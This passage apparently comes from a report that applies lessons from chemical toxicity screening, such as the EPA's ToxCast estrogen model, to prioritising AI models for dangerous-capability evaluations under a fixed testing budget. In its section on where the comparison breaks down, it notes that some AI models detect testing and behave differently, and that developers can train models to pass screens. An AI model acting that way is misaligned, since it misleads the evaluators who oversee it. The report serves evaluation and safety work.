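*Aᵢ* is the response of assay *i*, and *Rⱼ* is the strength of cause *j*, such as a true effect on the receptor or interference with one type of detector. *Fᵢⱼ* is 1 if cause *j* would affect assay *i* and 0 otherwise. For each concentration of a chemical, software finds the causes that best reproduce the measured responses, penalizing explanations that need many causes at once. The final score runs from 0, for no activity, to about 1, for the body's own estrogen.

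*Screening Chemicals for Estrogen Receptor Bioactivity Using a Computational Model* (Browne, Judson and colleagues, 2015) compared the scores with four sets of known results. The table counts inconclusive scores as flags and includes the figures from the paper's 2017 correction.

| Compared with | Active chemicals flagged | Inactive chemicals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Established cell and protein tests | 26 of 28 | 11 of 12 |
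| Animal studies that at least two teams had done | 29 of 30 | 8 of 13 |
| All suitable animal studies | 52 of 57 | 33 of 48 |
| The EPA's official tests of its first list of pesticides | None were active | 41 of 49 |

The team had rounded scores inconsistently, and correcting this lowered the specificity in the third row from 77% to 69%. Sensitivity is still 91%, which is very good for a method that uses no animals. The fourth row doesn't measure sensitivity, so a screen that passed every chemical would have scored 100% on it.

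No screen could have matched the animal studies perfectly, because the studies' results sometimes conflicted. Among chemicals with more than one suitable study, 26% had contradictory results. In young rats injected with bisphenol A, one study found an effect at 4 milligrams per kilogram a day, while another found none at 1,000.

The EPA accepted the model's results for 1,812 chemicals as a substitute for three of its official tests. *Development and Validation of a Computational Model for Androgen Receptor Activity* (2017) then applied the same approach to the androgen receptor, using 11 assays.

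The estrogen model probably succeeded where general prediction had failed because biologists already understood the pathway. They knew which steps to measure and had plenty of chemicals with known effects to check the model against. The animal studies also measured growth of the uterus, which estrogen causes directly. Liver tumours, by contrast, can develop in many ways, some of them unknown, and researchers can't design assays for steps they haven't identified.

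### Setting a cautious bound

In *Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate* (2019), Katie Paul Friedman of the EPA and her colleagues used the assays for something easier than predicting what harm a chemical would do. For each chemical, they took a dose near the low end of those at which the assays responded, and checked whether it was below the dose that regulators would take from animal studies as the starting point for a safety limit. It was lower for 89% of the 448 chemicals. For most of the other 48, the two doses were within a factor of ten.

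Assays can give a reliable lower bound on the dose that harms animals and still predict that dose badly. In an invented example, three chemicals harm animals at daily doses of 1, 10 and 100 milligrams per kilogram, and the assays give doses of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.2. Every assay dose is below the animal dose, but the assays make the most toxic chemical look the least toxic. In Thomas's data, the assays that couldn't predict animal results still gave a dose below the lowest harmful one in rats for about 94% of a subset of 59 chemicals, typically by a factor of 66.

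Setting a bound very low is also an easy way to make it safe. *Estimating provisional margins of exposure for data-poor chemicals using high-throughput computational methods* (Nicolas, Linakis and colleagues, 2022) compared the assays with thresholds of toxicological concern, which software assigns from chemical structure alone. The study divided each dose by estimated human exposure to get a margin of exposure for 709 ToxCast chemicals, of which 522 also had animal data. The margins from the structure-based thresholds were lower than the animal margins for 520 of the 522, and correlated with them better than the assay margins did (*r*² of 0.59 compared with 0.38).

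That comparison gives little evidence that a chemical's toxicity can be judged from its structure. All the margins for a chemical used the same exposure estimate, and 74% of the 709 chemicals belonged to one structural class with a single threshold, so much of the correlation must come from exposure. The structural method also raised concerns about more chemicals, giving 250 of the 709 a margin below 1, compared with 113 for the assays.

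Critics of the 448-chemical study pointed out that it relied heavily on well-studied pesticides and used far more assays than anyone would run on a new chemical. Paul Friedman, Thomas and colleagues responded in *Integration of New Approach Methods for the Assessment of Data Poor Chemicals* (2025) with a smaller set of assays and 201 chemicals, including more industrial ones. They had usable animal data for 158 of the chemicals.

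| Study | How it estimated the dose | Chemicals | Estimate below the animal dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Utility of In Vitro Bioactivity as a Lower Bound Estimate* | Low end of the ToxCast results | 448 | 89% |
| Nicolas and colleagues | Low end of the ToxCast results | 522 | 87.5% |
| Nicolas and colleagues | Threshold based on structure | 522 | 99.6% |
| Paul Friedman and colleagues | Lowest result from the smaller set | 158 | 88.6% |
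| Paul Friedman and colleagues | Median result from the smaller set | 158 | 53.2% |

The three figures near 89% aren't independent, because the studies share many chemicals and much of their data. The 2025 result is still encouraging, because the earlier study's bound had been too high for about a third of the 96 chemicals that the 2025 study took from it.

The last two rows show that the lowest result is more cautious than the median but less accurate. The median was within a factor of 100 of the animal dose for 85% of chemicals, compared with 57% for the lowest result, but the median was too high almost half the time. Neither explained more than about 15% of the variation in the animal doses. The assays can therefore help to clear a chemical if people's intake is far below the bound, but they rank the remaining chemicals poorly.

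### Known failures

Nicolas and colleagues say the assays' lack of liver metabolism is one likely reason that early ToxCast and Tox21 data predicted cancer poorly. It may also help explain why the bound failed more often for organophosphate and carbamate insecticides, which attack the nervous system. In the 2025 study, the estimated doses for two of these, aldicarb and dimethoate, were at least 1,000 times too high. Experts recognise the chemical structures of both as dangerous, so a simple structural rule would have flagged them.

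The opposite error, a false alarm, most often comes from general cell damage. A dying cell sets off many assays that have nothing to do with the cause of death. Judson, Magpantay and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how far below the damaging concentration each response occurred:

*Z* = (log *C* − log *A*) / 0.26

*C* is the typical concentration at which the chemical damages cells, *A* is the concentration that produced half the maximum response in the assay, and 0.26 measures the usual spread in the damage results. The logarithms are base 10. If a chemical damages cells at 30 micromolar and affects an estrogen assay at 3 micromolar, *Z* is 3.8 and the effect is probably specific. If it affects the assay only at 20 micromolar, *Z* is 0.7, and the response could easily be a side effect of the damage.

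Some chemicals can't be tested properly. Among chemicals with repeated animal studies, the estrogen model missed only one active chemical, a silicone compound called D4, which may have evaporated before the assays could detect it. Others break down in the solvent. Paul Friedman and colleagues had doubts about the quality of 22 of the roughly 100 chemicals new to their study, and simple measures such as molecular weight wouldn't have identified most of these in advance.

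A screen may also be unreliable for chemicals unlike those used to validate it. In *Chemistry domain of applicability evaluation*, Nelms, Antonijevic and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,947 of the chemicals on the EPA's hormone-testing list into 826 groups by structure. Only 557 groups contained a chemical that had been through the estrogen model, so there was no direct evidence for the other third. They also checked a cheaper model that uses only four assays. It missed only two of the chemicals that the full model flagged, but its agreement with the full model ranged from 50% to 100% across the 44 groups that allowed a useful comparison.

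Other harms had no suitable test. *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors*, written for European regulators, accepted the estrogen model but noted that laboratory-dish tests for thyroid effects weren't yet available. A test for one harm is weak evidence about another. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen that harms fetuses, scored 0.94 on the estrogen model, but a stem-cell test for developmental harm missed it.

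### Priority lists and the American programme

A priority list doesn't protect anyone until someone tests the chemicals on it. The EPA ordered tests of its first 67 pesticides in 2009, and companies took 15 of them off the market. It published a second list in 2013 but had ordered no tests from it by the middle of 2015. The EPA also had a good way to find estrogen-like chemicals, but largely didn't use it for either list. By mid-2015, the estrogen model had flagged 133 chemicals as likely to act like estrogen. None of them was among the 49 pesticides from the first list that Browne and colleagues compared, or the 57 chemicals from the second list that had been through the model.

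The programme has since lost some of its ability to produce new results. According to Nelms and colleagues, by 2024 the EPA could no longer run the full set of estrogen assays, and one of the four assays in the cheaper version was unavailable. In July 2025, the agency announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development, which had run ToxCast, and moving some of its scientists to other offices. Reassigned staff could speed up reviews of individual chemicals, but fewer people may be left to maintain the assays and develop new ones. It is unclear how much new screening the agency will do.

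The existing results are still useful, because a chemical screened in 2015 is the same chemical today. In 2026, Hill and colleagues cleaned the ToxCast and Tox21 data for reuse. Other governments also use the methods. Health Canada's *Science approach document* compared assay-based doses with animal doses for 46 chemicals and proposed using the ratio of activity to exposure to set priorities. *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* (Beal, Gagne and colleagues, 2021) identifies missing data, including data on how the body processes each chemical, as the main limit on wider use.

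### Lessons that carry over to AI

The comparison with AI that follows is an inference from these toxicologists' results. None of them was writing about AI, and nobody has tested the comparison as a whole.

The clearest lesson is to validate a screen on known positives. Clearing 49 harmless models would provide as little evidence of an AI screen's sensitivity as the EPA's first list did for the estrogen model. Evaluators can make their own positives by training models to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and they should include obvious, weak and partly hidden examples. Even 28 positives, as many as the estrogen model had in its first comparison, would leave a lot of doubt about an AI screen's sensitivity. Evaluators should also hold some models out when choosing questions, to avoid the bias that Thomas found.

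Traditional validation of a chemical test takes 7 to 10 years, which is far too long for AI. Browne and colleagues used a faster method, in which a new test qualifies by producing the correct results on a fixed set of reference chemicals. AI evaluators could likewise keep a shared set of reference models and try every new screen on it. Laboratories can buy most reference chemicals, but someone would have to guard any dangerous models in the set against theft.

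The estrogen model also suggests that evaluators should screen for several steps along each particular route to harm. Hacking seems the best candidate, because evaluators can separately test whether an AI model finds a flaw, exploits it and moves through a network. A biological attack includes physical steps that are harder to test. But a screen as good as the estrogen model would still not be specific enough on its own. With the estrogen model's corrected specificity of 69%, it would flag about 6,200 of the 19,980 harmless AI models in the invented case.

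Toxicologists correct for general cell damage because it can be mistaken for estrogen activity. AI test scores could be corrected for general ability in the same way, since a model might do well on a hazardous-knowledge test only because it is good at exams. But general ability is part of what makes an AI model dangerous, so subtracting it could hide the strongest models. The correction is more useful for finding derivative models trained for a narrow purpose, which may score much higher on one dangerous subject than their general ability would predict.

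Combining hazard with exposure also carries over to AI, though the margins of exposure give reason for caution. A ranking of AI models could match expert judgments mainly because both account for downloads, even if its hazard scores were nearly worthless. Evaluators should therefore validate the hazard scores separately. Exposure data is also less useful for AI, because a single capable user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas a chemical usually does little harm at a low enough dose.

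Evaluators should state which kinds of model each screen applies to, based on the kinds they used to validate it. A screen validated on chat models may not work on a protein-design model or a model made by merging others. A model that crashes or refuses most of the questions is like a chemical that has evaporated from its test well, and evaluators should record it as untested.

An AI model that passes a screen should get low priority for further testing, but a pass should never count as proof of safety. The estrogen model gave inconclusive scores to 276 of the 1,812 chemicals, or 15%, and Browne and colleagues intended these to get further testing. An AI screen needs a similar middle category, but 15% of 20,000 distinct models is 3,000, so most of those would have to go through another cheap test before any expert review.

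Evaluators can also set a cautious bound on each model's capabilities by using its best result with any set of tools or instructions. The best result tends to rise with more attempts, just as the lowest dose from a set of assays tends to fall with more assays, so evaluators should give each model the same number of attempts when ranking them.

The EPA's two lists also suggest that, before running a screen, evaluators should agree on who will test the models it flags, by when, and what will happen if nobody does.

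### Where the comparison breaks down

Error rates from chemical screening may make AI screening look more reliable than it is. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and a developer can train a model to pass. Toxicologists have to guard against contaminated samples and faulty detectors, but not against chemicals that behave differently because they are being tested.

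A screening result goes out of date much sooner for an AI model than for a chemical. Changing a chemical's structure produces a different chemical, which needs its own assessment. But users can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified model under a similar name, or connect the unchanged model to new tools. In toxicology, the closest equivalent to a new tool is probably a mixture in which one chemical makes another more harmful, but a model can work with a new tool the day the tool is released.

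AI evaluators have few confirmed cases of harm to check their tests against, and this is probably the hardest difference from chemical screening to overcome. Browne and colleagues found 442 suitable animal studies of 103 chemicals for a single hormone effect. AI evaluators have a few incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and a few trials with human volunteers. They will mostly have to validate screening tests against full evaluations, which are only estimates of danger. That is like checking one assay against a better assay without learning what happens in the body. Toxicologists can also learn from a moderate error by comparing the test result with later animal or human data, but a single confirmed case of the worst AI harms would be a disaster.

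AI models are easier to test than chemicals in some ways. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them exactly, and the copies stay the same in storage, while some chemicals evaporate or break down. Two laboratories can run the same test on identical copies, with the same software and settings, and trace the cause of any disagreement. Toxicologists can't do that with two groups of rats, as the studies of bisphenol A show. A model's answers still vary from run to run, but evaluators can easily measure this by repeating the test. These advantages mostly disappear when a company offers a model only through its own service, because the company may change the model or its filters between tests.

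Evaluators can also examine the model itself, whereas a toxicologist who uses cells studies a stand-in for a person. They can change one thing at a time, such as the refusals, the tools or the training data, and see how the result changes. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, they can build the whole network and let the model try. This is much closer to the real harm than a glowing cell in a chemical screen is to a tumour, so AI screens for hacking could eventually predict harm better than most chemical screens have. Tests for biological weapons still leave out the person, the laboratory and the physical materials, so evaluators there face much the same gap as toxicologists.

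## Dividing a fixed testing budget

Screens, risk scores and random samples all produce lists of models to test. The evaluators in the invented case can fully evaluate only 40 models a year, so they still have to choose among them. A risk score estimates how much harm a model might do, but testing the model prevents harm only if the result changes what someone does.

### What a test is worth

The value of a test is the harm avoided because its result changes a decision, less the cost of the test:

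*V* = Σ *P*(*r*) × [*L*(*a*₀ | *r*) − *L*(*aᵣ* | *r*)] − *C*

Here *r* is a possible result and *P*(*r*) is its probability. *a*₀ is what people would do without the test, and *aᵣ* is what they would do after seeing result *r*. *L* is the expected loss from each choice, given that result, and *C* is the cost of the test. If a result wouldn't change what people do, the difference in the brackets is zero. The losses should include the benefits people would miss if a harmless model were withheld.

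In this invented example, releasing a dangerous model causes $1 billion of harm on average, and withholding a harmless one costs $100 million in lost benefits. The test costs $1 million and is always right.

| Model | Chance that it is dangerous | Decision without a test | Expected loss without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Withhold | $5 million | $4 million |
| B | 10% | Withhold | $90 million | $89 million |
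| C | 1% | Release | $10 million | $9 million |
| D | 50% | Release, whatever the result | $500 million | −$1 million |

Model A is the most likely to be dangerous, but testing it achieves little because the developer would withhold the model anyway. Testing is most useful for model B, because its developer has the most reason to be unsure. Model D has by far the largest expected loss, but testing it is a waste of money unless someone can first persuade the developer to act on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override even accurate test results.

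An imperfect test makes the contrast between A and B sharper. Suppose the test misses 20% of dangerous models. Model A would still have a 79% chance of being dangerous after passing, so the developer would withhold it either way and the test would be worth nothing. A pass would reduce model B's chance of being dangerous to about 2%, low enough for the developer to release it, and the test would still be worth $69 million.

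Evaluators will rarely have figures as good as these. They can get much of the benefit by asking the developer or regulator, before a test, what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing whatever the result, the evaluators should usually test another model instead. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler measure for chemicals, the cost of a test relative to the probability of a correct decision. This avoids putting a price on a catastrophe, but it treats a needless restriction and a missed danger as equally bad.

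One result can also change many decisions, so testing a base model's worst-case variant may be far more useful than testing any one derivative.

### Before release, after release, and after the weights are public

The value of a test also depends on what people can still do when the result arrives. A developer with an unreleased checkpoint can delay the release, add safeguards, limit access or keep the weights under tighter security. A company that hosts a released model can still withdraw it or filter requests, but it can't undo harm that has already happened, and nobody can recall weights that have been published.

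Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 million of harm a month for two years after its release, and a full evaluation takes a month. The host of a closed model withdraws it as soon as the result arrives. For an open model, warnings and defences prevent a fifth of the remaining harm.

| Model | Start of the evaluation | Harm avoided if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased checkpoint | A month before release | $240 million |
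| Hosted model | Day of release | $230 million |
| Hosted model | A year after release | $110 million |
| Open weights | Day of release | $46 million |
| Open weights | A year after release | $22 million |

On these numbers, an open model that is already public would have to be five times as likely to be dangerous as a newly hosted one to get the same place in the queue. A model whose developer is about to publish the weights should go near the front, because the same test would be much less useful a few weeks later. The table leaves out harm during internal use, so evaluation should start sooner for a checkpoint that staff or automated agents already use.

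A test result that arrives after a model's weights are released can still help. Software companies can hurry to fix the kinds of flaw the model is good at finding, and DNA synthesis companies can screen orders more strictly. Model hubs and hosting services can withdraw the model, which won't stop a determined attacker but removes the easiest ways to get it. The developer can hold back the next version, and evaluators can reassess models they cleared by comparison with this one.

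How much this helps depends on the harm. Defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, while developing a new vaccine takes much longer. Attackers could also learn from a published result which model to download, so evaluators should first warn the people who can build defences.

### The chance of noticing a dangerous level

Evaluators must also decide which levels of danger to test for. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this choice mathematically. It places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. Each level *u* has a detection rate *r*(*u*), which rises with the quality of the tests at that level. The evaluators' estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is a lower bound.

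Suppose the AI model's true level is *y*, which is above a danger threshold *y*\*. The chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

*P* = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*

If the rate is constant, the integral is the rate multiplied by the overshoot, *y* − *y*\*. With a rate of 0.5 per unit and an overshoot of two units, *P* = 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, so evaluators would have a 37% chance of believing that the AI model was still below the threshold. Doubling the rate would raise *P* to 86%.

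A lack of tests at the upper levels makes evaluators much more likely to overlook that AI models have crossed the threshold. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a rate of 0.5 at every level, evaluators have an 8% chance of not having noticed the crossing by the time AI models reach the top of the scale. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody could afford to build harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%.

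Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide each period's budget between tests close to the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who test only near the frontier will underestimate danger by more and more if it rises faster than they expect. If they test only for a distant threshold, they won't see AI models approaching it and may have no response ready. Evaluators who start late have to build more tests in less time and know less about the trend.

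Detecting that a model has crossed a threshold also requires different tests from measuring how far past it the model has gone. Suppose a team has a total detection effort of 2 to allocate above a threshold at level 5. If it puts all of that effort between levels 5 and 6, it has an 86% chance of detecting a model at level 6. If it spreads the effort evenly from level 5 to level 9, that chance falls to 39%, and only models at level 9 or above have an 86% chance of being detected. Concentrated tests are therefore better for detecting a crossing, but they can't distinguish a model at level 6 from one at level 9, which may need a very different response.

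The formula assumes that tests never give false positives, although real tests give many. It also uses a single scale, which can't represent a model that is dangerous in biology but harmless in hacking, or one whose skills are dangerous only in combination. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations, so the 0.5 is illustrative. The formula is useful for comparing ways to spend a budget, but its 63% shouldn't be reported as the chance of catching a real system.

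Following the general trend may take only a small part of the budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best benchmark scores that models reach at each level of training compute. By choosing the most informative models across the whole range, it nearly recovered the full estimate with about 20% of the evaluation budget, and with as little as 5% on two of the benchmarks. These benchmarks tested ordinary abilities. A trend in the best scores could show evaluators when they will need the next level of tests, but it won't reveal a little-known derivative model with one dangerous skill.

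### Accuracy against delay

A slower test is usually more accurate, but people may suffer harm while they wait for it. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, worked out how to weigh the two for chemicals:

Net benefit = value of an immediate result − cost of delay − cost of testing

They compared two hypothetical tests. The fast one takes a year, costs $5,000 and narrows the plausible range of a chemical's toxicity to a factor of 10,000. The slow one takes five years, costs $5 million and narrows the range to a factor of 100. They also imagined two regulators, one that weighs the cost of controlling a chemical against the cost of illness, and one that acts only when it is at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a set limit. The table gives the net benefit of each test for a chemical that can kill,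 over 20 years and a population of 350 million.

| Uncertainty before testing | Regulator | Fast test | Slow test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity known to within a factor of 10 million | Weighs costs | $7.0 billion | −$2.3 billion |
| The same | Applies a risk limit | $28.9 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Toxicity known to within a factor of 100,000 | Weighs costs | $0.65 billion | $0.70 billion |
| The same | Applies a risk limit | $0.17 billion | $1.4 billion |
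| Toxicity known to within a factor of 100,000, exposure also uncertain | Weighs costs | $1.6 billion | −$4.6 billion |
| The same | Applies a risk limit | $0.02 billion | $6.2 billion |

The fast test did better in half of these cases. It was most useful when the regulator knew very little, because even a rough result then ruled out many possibilities. In the first row, an immediate result would have been worth $11.3 billion from the slow test and $9.8 billion from the fast test, but waiting for the slow test cost $13.5 billion.

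When a regulator with a risk limit already knew something about the chemical, the slow test let it reach a decision 53% of the time, compared with only 9% for the fast test (fourth row). A rough test is of little use to someone who won't act on a rough result. Likewise, if a developer will restrict a model only after a full evaluation confirms the danger, an AI screen is useful only for choosing which models to evaluate.

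The fast test gave the higher return per dollar in all six cases because it cost a thousandth as much as the slow test. With a fixed budget, return per dollar may matter more than the benefit per test, because the money for one slow test would cover fast tests of 1,000 chemicals.

*EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework to two methods that the agency could actually use. In the new one, scientists give rats a chemical for five days and measure changes in gene activity. The traditional one is a two-year rodent study. According to *The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)* (Harrill, 2024), the new method takes less than a year and costs about $200,000, while the traditional one takes eight years, including the assessment, and costs about $4 million.

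The study covered 360 scenarios, half with a regulator who weighs costs and half with a regulator who has a risk limit. For the regulator who weighs costs, the fast method had the highest net benefit in 82% of scenarios, and no testing was best in the other 18%. For the regulator with a risk limit, the fast method was best in 89% and no testing in 7%, leaving about 4% for the slow method. In a typical scenario with medium exposure, the regulator who weighs costs gained $101 billion from the fast method and lost $26 billion from the slow one. Without any delay, the slow method would have been worth more ($143 billion compared with $112 billion), but its delay cost $169 billion, compared with $11 billion for the fast method.

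At high exposure, both methods had a negative value for the regulator who weighs costs, because the expected harm was so large that waiting even six months for a result did more harm than the result was worth. The slow method did better than the fast one at the lowest exposure with a risk limit, where delay did almost no harm.

The EPA was assessing its own product, so its assumptions about accuracy deserve some suspicion. The draft *Case Study Results* (Hagiwara, 2023) assumed that the fast method was much less certain. The fast method still beat the slow one in every scenario for the regulator who weighs costs, but in only six for the regulator with a risk limit. The general preference for speed seems fairly robust, though the dollar figures are not.

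The framework also assumes that regulators take no new action until the test is finished. If they could restrict a chemical temporarily, delay would do less harm and the slow method would look better. AI developers often have this option. When OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused some internal work and kept testing, so a slower evaluation did not necessarily prolong the risk. If a model already looks very dangerous, the developer should restrict it first and then decide whether a test is worth the money.

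### Two screens and 40 places

In the hypothetical case, the first screen flagged 1,017 of the 20,000 distinct models, and 18 of those flagged were dangerous. Suppose evaluators now run another screen on those 1,017, with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct models | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 18 | 999 | 1,017 |
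| Flagged by both screens | 14.4 | 20.0 | 34.4 |

The team can fully evaluate all 34 models in a year and will find about 14 dangerous ones. Testing 40 chosen at random from the original 1,017 would have found 0.7 on average. The screens miss about six of the 20 dangerous models, two at the first screen and three or four at the second. Together they have a specificity of 99.9%. Under the earlier assumption of two bell curves, a single screen strict enough to match that specificity would have caught only 43% of the dangerous models, compared with 72% for the pair.

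The second screen has to be quick. The team's 40 places amount to 800 working days, and 34 full evaluations take almost 690 of them. If the screening has to fit into the rest, the team has less than an hour for each of the 1,017 models. At half a day per model, the second screen would take as long as 25 full evaluations.

**Shared errors.** The calculation assumes that the second screen is as accurate on models the first one flagged as on models in general. This is often false. For example, two sets of exam questions will probably both flag a harmless model that is good at exams. The next table shows how the results change as the screens' false alarms overlap more.

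| False alarms from the first screen that the second also flags | Models left | Dangerous among them | Dangerous models found with 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 34 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 10% | 114 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
| 40% (complete overlap) | 416 | 16 | 1.5 |

The last row assumes that the screens also miss the same dangerous models. This slightly increases the number of dangerous models left, because the two that the first screen missed are among the four that the second would have missed anyway. Shared false alarms are a far bigger problem, because they make the list too long for the 40 places. The second screen should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as a short hacking task after a written test. Evaluators also need to measure its accuracy on models that the first screen has flagged, because its accuracy on all models could be very misleading.

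One advantage of complete overlap is that all four models would probably have been missed for the same reason, such as refusals, so evaluators who suspected that reason could look for other models like them.

If the errors are independent, evaluators can use the five or six of the 40 places left over to test randomly chosen models that a screen rejected. Reserving ten places for these checks would leave 30 for flagged models, and the team would find 12.6 dangerous models on average instead of 14.4. Even if all ten checks went to the 983 models that only the second screen rejected, the chance of finding a missed dangerous model would be less than 4%.

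Checks on rejected models are meant to detect a screen that has stopped working. If one in ten of the rejected models were dangerous, six checks a year would have a 47% chance of finding at least one in the first year and a 96% chance over five years. That is slow, but the checks take no places from flagged models when those places would otherwise be empty. A team that suspects a problem should test fewer flagged models and more rejected ones to find out sooner.

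Evaluators can also shorten each full evaluation. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) used early results to decide how many times to repeat each scenario in tests of AI agents. With 6% of the full set of trials, this method found 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as dividing the same trials equally among scenarios. The paper warns that a scenario with few trials should count as unexamined, not safe. The method is better suited to finding failures than to showing that a model is safe.

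### How budgets go wrong

**Choosing by access.** Outside evaluators can test a closed model properly only if its developer cooperates. Axios reported that this cooperation is voluntary, so evaluators tend to test models from willing developers. This is partly reasonable, because a developer that invites a test may be more likely to act on the result. But the models that most need outside scrutiny may belong to developers that refuse it, and results from volunteers alone will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

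Evaluators also get different amounts of access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can query the model but get minimal information about it. The middle level adds partial access to its internals and substantial information, and the highest gives full access and comprehensive information. Evaluators should record the level beside every result, since failing to find danger at the lowest level is much weaker evidence of safety than failing to find it at the highest.

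The LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes the dilemma evaluators face when a developer refuses them access. If they publish their best guess, a developer with surprisingly bad results is better off hiding them. If they give a bad score for refusing access, readers can't take their scores at face value, and the developer can say the evaluators don't know what they are talking about. Triage makes this easier, because evaluators can move a model up the queue for lack of access without calling it dangerous. They can then test the public version, or ask a regulator that has the power to demand more access.

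Several institutes may want to test the same famous model. Suppose each evaluation has an independent 80% chance of detecting a real danger. A second evaluation of the same model raises the chance of detection by 16 percentage points and a third by about three, while a first evaluation of another equally risky model raises it by 80 points for that model. Repeats add even less if the institutes use similar methods. Repeating a test makes sense when the stakes are very high or the first team had poor access, but institutes should do so deliberately. A shared register of planned and finished tests and their methods would prevent most accidental repeats.

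*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests a related rule. If two evaluations are equally effective at assessing a risk, only the less burdensome one is necessary. But it says researchers don't yet have good methods for making this comparison, because an evaluation provides several kinds of information.

**Stale queues.** Testing a model can become less useful while it waits in the queue, because its developer may withdraw it or publish a stronger one that attackers will prefer. Testing an old model can also become more urgent, for example when a ready-to-run copy appears. Evaluators should therefore recalculate the order at least monthly and reconsider what each result would change. Models that are already public will also tend to slip down the queue for a less defensible reason. Bova and colleagues point out that evaluators have to balance further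 work on these models against preparing for the next release, which has a strict deadline. Evaluators could reserve a few places for public models so that they aren't postponed every time a deadline approaches.

**No rule for reopening a case.** A full evaluation covers a model as people could use it at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the risks may change when someone connects the model to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. Without a rule, a cleared model may stay cleared until something goes wrong. Evaluators could fix the conditions in advance:

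| What has changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Users can connect the model to a new kind of tool | The harms that the tool could contribute to |
| A new scaffold or training method gets more out of similar models | The base model's worst-case variant |
| A reference model turns out to be dangerous | Every model cleared by comparison with it |
| Someone reports a serious incident | The model involved, then its close relatives |
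| The result has reached its expiry date | A screen, then a full evaluation if the score has risen |

Under a rule of this kind, the EPA may update a fast chemical assessment when new data or methods could change the result, and may retire it once someone publishes a traditional study and a full assessment.

Evaluators can set the expiry date with a method that developers use because they can't run evaluations constantly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers choose a safety buffer, measured in effective compute or months, and set a pass mark that indicates a model is at least that far from a dangerous level. If the buffer is six months and a full evaluation takes one month, the next evaluation has to start within five months.

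In the invented case, the team should have room to re-test some models. The number of public models on Hugging Face increased by 22% in the first seven months of 2026, or about 40% a year at that rate. If the number of distinct models grew as fast and the share of dangerous ones stayed the same, the list would gain 8,000 models in the second year, and about 14 of them would reach full evaluation after the two screens. That would leave 26 places for random checks and reopened cases. But the share of dangerous models will probably rise as open models improve, so the team shouldn't count on having all 26.
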